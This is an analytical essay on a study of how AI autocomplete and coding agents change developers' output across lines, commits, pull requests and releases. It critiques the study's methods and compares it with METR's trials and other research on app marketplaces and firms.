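The Copilot trials tested only autocomplete and measured output only up to the pull request. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer and colleagues, also studies the coding agents that arrived in 2025 and follows developers' work through to release.

A sync agent writes and edits code while the developer supervises in real time. The developer describes a change, the agent makes it and runs the code, and the developer approves the result or asks for another attempt. An async agent takes a task, such as fixing a bug, and works on it alone until it submits a pull request for review. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, so the distinction depends partly on how closely the developer supervises.

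The economists divide software production into six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases, which are packaged versions of the program for users. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines. Sync agents also edit whole files and help developers prepare commits and pull requests, while async agents can produce pull requests by themselves.

### A match from the year before

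The economists dated each adoption from traces the tools leave. Microsoft's records show when a subscriber first used Copilot's agent. Claude Code reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so they treated a developer's first change to such a file as the start of adoption.

They then matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. For example, someone who adopted Claude Code on June 10, 2025 would be matched with someone who submitted a pull request on June 10, 2024. Among the candidates, they chose the developer whose number of commits over the previous eleven weeks was closest to the adopter's. For tools whose adoption they dated from subscription or usage records, they matched on the week instead of the day.

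They used a comparison from a year earlier because a developer who seems to avoid AI in 2025 may be using it privately, and one who does avoid it may be losing interest in programming. However, other changes between the two years can affect the comparison.

The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting had passed. Standard errors are in parentheses. The async column compares the agents' own output with the developer's output before adoption.

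| Layer | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% (17.6) | +741% (19.2) | +658% (74.7) |
| Files | +51% (4.5) | +187% (4.3) | +52% (3.7) |
| Commits | +36% (2.9) | +109% (2.7) | +34% (2.1) |
| Pull requests | +11% (2.7) | +65% (2.3) | +72% (5.6) |
| Projects | +14% (1.7) | +26% (1.0) | +14% (0.4) |
| Releases | +10% (4.1) | +20% (2.6) | No estimate |

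The study's headline figures are sums of these separate estimates. For commits, 36 + 109 + 34 is about 180%, and for releases, 10 + 20 is 30%. The economists did not follow any one group of developers from no AI to all three kinds of tools. The autocomplete estimates come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025, many of whom probably already had autocomplete. If so, it would make more sense to multiply the effects, which gives about 230% for commits and 33% for releases.

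The 180% includes async agents but the 30% does not, because these agents can't publish a release. Without them, the comparison is 145% more commits against 30% more releases, which is still a wide gap. However, the sync sample includes people who adopted async agents, so the 20% may include releases that those agents' code made possible.

Quartz and LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) instead compared a 741% increase in lines of code with a 20% increase in releases. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since agents tend to write longer code for the same task. LeadDev's headline also goes further than the evidence, because releases rose.

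### How much of the rise comes from the tools

To check whether developers had simply adopted the tools at the start of a busy period, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, showed no clear long-run gain. Adopters of Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, made 23% more commits. Docker is a good comparison for Claude Code because the economists date the adoption of each from a particular file. Even if the whole 23% came from busy periods rather than Docker, sync agents would still have raised commits by about 86%.

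The same test leaves a much smaller increase in releases. Docker adopters had 12.4% more releases, autocomplete users 10.2% more, and users of sync agents 20.3% more. Subtracting the Docker figure leaves no increase for autocomplete and about 8 points for sync agents, with a standard error of about 5. This may subtract too much, since developers may adopt Docker because they are preparing a release. But the 30% could well be too high, in which case even less of the extra code reaches users.

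Demirer and colleagues also say their autocomplete estimate agrees with the Copilot experiments, but their 36% is for commits and the experiments' 26% is for pull requests. For pull requests, the new study found an 11% increase, which is within the experiments' wide margin of error. For commits, the experiments found 13.6%, which is 22 points below the new study's 36%, and the standard error of that gap is only about 10 points. Either the new method overstates the rise in commits or open-source developers gained more than company employees did.

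The percentages are averages across developers, so they don't measure growth in the total amount of software. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another goes from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 13% more commits. In the study, less active developers had far larger percentage gains. In an alternative calculation in the study's appendix, sync agents raised commits by 12% among the tenth of developers who had previously made the most commits. Among the tenth with the most releases, the effect on releases was −0.7% (SE 2.1).

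The economists' method of counting releases also has problems. Each week, they count how many of the projects a developer has committed to in the past twelve weeks put out a release, no matter who published it. Developers with sync agents worked on 26% more projects, so their count could have risen by 20% even if no project released more often. On the other hand, the calculation excludes developers who had no releases before adoption, which removes nearly nine in ten of those in the sync sample, including anyone whom AI helped to ship a first product.

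The release effect also differs greatly between tools. It was 29% for Claude Code and 38% for GitHub's async agent, but about 1% for GitHub's sync agent and almost exactly zero for Codex. Claude Code may be a better tool, or it may attract more skilled programmers, since people mostly operate it by typing commands. The study can't separate these explanations.

Finally, the data cover only public projects. The economists checked their method against GitHub's internal records for November 2025 and found that it had identified 24% of async agent users. The rest used the agents only on private projects. Among the identified users, 73% of agent use was public, so the study covers these developers fairly fully but provides little evidence about companies' internal software.

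### The weak-link argument

The economists explain the shrinking effects with an idea that goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory of production. When a product needs several steps, speeding up one helps only until another, such as code review, holds up the work.

In their structural model, each layer combines the output of the layer below with further effort, such as review. Suppose output at one layer is multiplied by A and the effort at the next layer stays the same. Output at the next layer is then multiplied by

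gain = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly a layer responds to a small increase in the layer below. If θ is 0.75, 1% more code gives about 0.75% more finished files. σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above one, plenty of code can make up for a lack of review. If it is below one, code and review are complements, and the scarcer one limits output.

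Demirer and colleagues chose the values that best fit the autocomplete results, because autocomplete acts on only one layer. They got θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete users wrote 228% more lines, so A is 3.28 and the gain in files is

[0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3) = [0.021 + 0.25]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.54

The model therefore predicts about 54% more files, and the observed rise was 51%. Putting 1.54 back into the formula as the new A gives 30% more commits (36% observed). Repeating this step three more times gives 19% more pull requests (11% observed), 13% more projects (14% observed) and 9% more releases (10% observed).

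Almost all of the sum in the brackets is the 0.25 that represents effort at the next layer. Unlimited code would remove only the 0.021, so code alone could multiply the number of files by at most 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, a 59% increase. Sync agents raised the number by 187%, which implies that they also help turn code into finished files. Over all five steps, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, less than half the rise with sync agents.

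These values are much less certain than the effects they summarize. The economists estimated two numbers from five results, assumed both are the same at every layer, and gave no margin of error. They describe the exercise as suggestive. The ceiling is also very sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.25, unlimited code could quadruple the next layer's output. The model also holds human effort fixed at each layer, although a developer who writes code faster could spend the time saved on review.

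The Docker results raise the more basic possibility that some of the decline comes from how the study measures activity. For example, line counts vary far more than release counts, and would do so even if no reviewer were overloaded. Docker adopters wrote 183% more lines, but changed 68% more files, made 23% more commits and had 12% more releases, which is close to the autocomplete pattern used to estimate σ.

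*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a bottleneck, using records of coding, task tracking and calendars from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Only part of the productivity gain reached the firms' software output. The paper's data include the reviews themselves and cover work inside companies, which the GitHub study mostly leaves out.

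### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four marketplaces. On Apple's App Store, new apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, though growth began before coding agents arrived. On Google Play, new apps fell to about 42,000 a month in January 2025 after a long decline, and have since recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

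The economists then measured the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, counting ratings on Apple's store and downloads on Google Play and Chrome's store. The totals for Apple and Google Play stayed roughly flat between 2024 and 2025, while Chrome's continued to fall. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

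One explanation is low quality. AI makes apps easier to publish, but developers still have to test them and find out what users want. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a study of the AI code editor Cursor, gives this some support. According to the summary in *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), projects that adopted Cursor sped up only briefly, while the increases in code complexity and warnings from automated checks lasted. The other explanation is slow discovery. People have limited attention, search rankings have limited space, and users may take more than three months to find a good app. The marketplace data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

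Demirer and colleagues go too far in concluding that the evidence rules out a benefit from apps that suit particular users better. If new Apple apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least that small audience would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some people could have switched to an app they like better without using more apps in total.

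### Conflicting results and newer tools

The best-known contrary result comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. In the first half of 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

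METR began a second trial in August 2025, and this time the estimates suggest a speedup. METR (2026) reports that ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

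METR's first trial could be consistent with the GitHub study. The trial timed individual tasks, and a developer who runs several agents at once can produce more even if no single task goes faster. Its participants were also experienced contributors, and in the GitHub study the most active developers gained least.

The findings also differ on who benefits. In a study published in *Science*, Daniotti et al. (2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in Python code on GitHub. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of such functions in the United States by the end of 2024. Developers who went from no AI to that level made 3.6% more commits. Among experienced developers the increase was 6.2%, while early-career developers, who used AI more, had no statistically significant gain.

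This differs from the weak evidence in the Copilot trials that newer employees gained more. It is easier to reconcile with the finding that less active developers gained most, because an experienced programmer may commit code only occasionally. The overall effect is small partly because the classifier makes mistakes, which bias the estimate toward zero. The data also end before coding agents became common.

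Newer models seem to have larger effects. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the increase in commits leveled off during 2025 and then rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose tool ran on the same model throughout, showed no similar rise. Demirer and colleagues infer that the growth came more from better models than from practice. They also expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of the work that comes after coding.

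The people using these tools have also changed, so the early adopters may not be typical of current users. The economists identified about 143,000 Codex users up to December 2025. By June 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than 5 million a week, according to *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026).

At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Code normally passes review before developers merge it, so this suggests that review can keep up with a much larger volume, at least at a company that builds the tools. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modeling and conclusion.
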